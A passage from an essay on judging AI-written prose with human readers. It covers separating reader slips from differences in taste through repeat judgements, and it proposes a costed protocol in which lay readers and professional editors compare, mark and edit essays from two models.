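A compromise is to model groups of readers. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) identified which features of a text best predicted each reader's judgements, then sorted the readers into two groups on that basis alone. General readers mostly fell into one group and literary experts into the other, while literature students were more evenly divided. But the readers came from five studies that used different texts, so some of the difference between the groups may be due to what they read.

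### When is disagreement only noise?

Readers can disagree because someone is careless, because they understand the question differently, or because they like different things. Carelessness is often easy to detect. Chung and colleagues removed two of their first 15 people for spending less than ten seconds on each pair. A clearer question can fix misunderstandings, such as the editors' confusion over what "fluency" meant.

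Researchers can tell slips from differences in taste by asking the same reader to judge the same pair of texts twice. Suppose all readers share one taste but pick the wrong text 10% of the time. A reader will then repeat their own choice in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases, and two different readers will agree equally often. If readers repeat their own choices 82% of the time but agree with one another only 60% of the time, slips can't explain the difference. If both rates are 60%, there is no evidence that their tastes differ.

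The test is imperfect, because readers may remember their first choice or change their minds. It still helps in deciding whether to collect more judgements, which will average out slips but won't make two groups with different tastes agree. Similarly, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that asking an automated judge seven times reduces random variation but leaves real uncertainty about which text is better.

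### A proposed protocol

Suppose a publisher wants to know which of two models writes better essays of about 800 words, and what is wrong with each model's work. The protocol proposed below is based on the evidence above, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

Each model writes one essay for each of 40 prompts, and every essay is used, including the bad ones. Ten lay readers and ten professional editors each read eight pairs, so two people from each group judge every pair. With 80 choices per group, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points if the two readers of each pair choose independently, and about 16 if they always agree. It will be wider if some readers consistently favour one model. Forty essays per model are enough to detect a strong preference, such as the experts' preference for human writing over the prompted models, but not a slight one. Using more readers and fewer essays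 would save little money and make the result depend too much on a few prompts.

| Step | Minutes per lay reader | Minutes per editor |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the better essay in eight pairs | 60 | 60 |
| Mark faults in two of the pairs | 20 | 20 |
| Edit one essay by each model | 10 | 55 |
| Compare the two models' sets of essays | 5 | 5 |
| Give reasons | 10 | 10 |
| Choose again in two pairs a week later | 15 | 15 |

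The readers first choose between the two essays without knowing who or what wrote them, so nothing prompts them to look for particular faults. They can also say that both are bad. This step takes the longest, but the readers spend most of that time on reading they would have to do for the later steps anyway.

They then mark up to three places in each essay where they would object or lose interest. They can also report that something is missing without saying where. Both readers of a pair of essays mark it, so their marks can be compared. They aren't told in advance which pairs they will mark, because expecting to mark faults may change how they read.

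For the editing step, the organisers randomly pick one essay by each model. Editors can move, cut or add whole paragraphs, and leave a note where the essay needs a fact they would have to look up. These notes are worth counting because they distinguish missing content from clumsy expression. Lay readers only cross out what they would cut, which is quicker and doesn't require them to write well. Three other editors then compare each professionally edited essay with the original, since edits don't always help.

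Next, the organisers sort the essays each reader has seen into two sets, one for each unnamed model. The reader says which model they would rather keep reading and points out any habits they notice. Eight essays are usually enough for a frequent device to appear several times. This step takes little extra work because the reader has already read the essays.

Readers give their reasons last, so the reasons can't affect their choices or edits. The organisers treat these reasons as suggestions and check them against the marks and edits. A week later, each reader judges two of the pairs again with the essays in the opposite order. The forty repeated choices give only a rough estimate of how consistent the readers are, but without them the publisher couldn't tell whether a choice reflected a reader's taste or a slip.

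The judging, including the check on the edits, would cost about $1,600 at $35 an hour for editors and $20 an hour for lay readers. A publisher who only wants to know which model wins could stop after the first step and spend about $550. Somebody has to check the essays' facts separately, because readers may not notice a convincing error.

The publisher should report each group's results separately. Averaging the two groups in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's contest, for example, would have suggested a moderate preference for the human passages over those from prompted models, although neither group's preference was moderate. A publisher of literary essays might give more weight to the editors, while a publisher of household advice might give more to the lay readers.

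The order of the steps is the least certain part of the proposal, but it is easy to test. Half of the readers could give their reasons before choosing, and the other half after. If the jam experiment is a good guide, the choices of those who give reasons first should be less consistent a week later.
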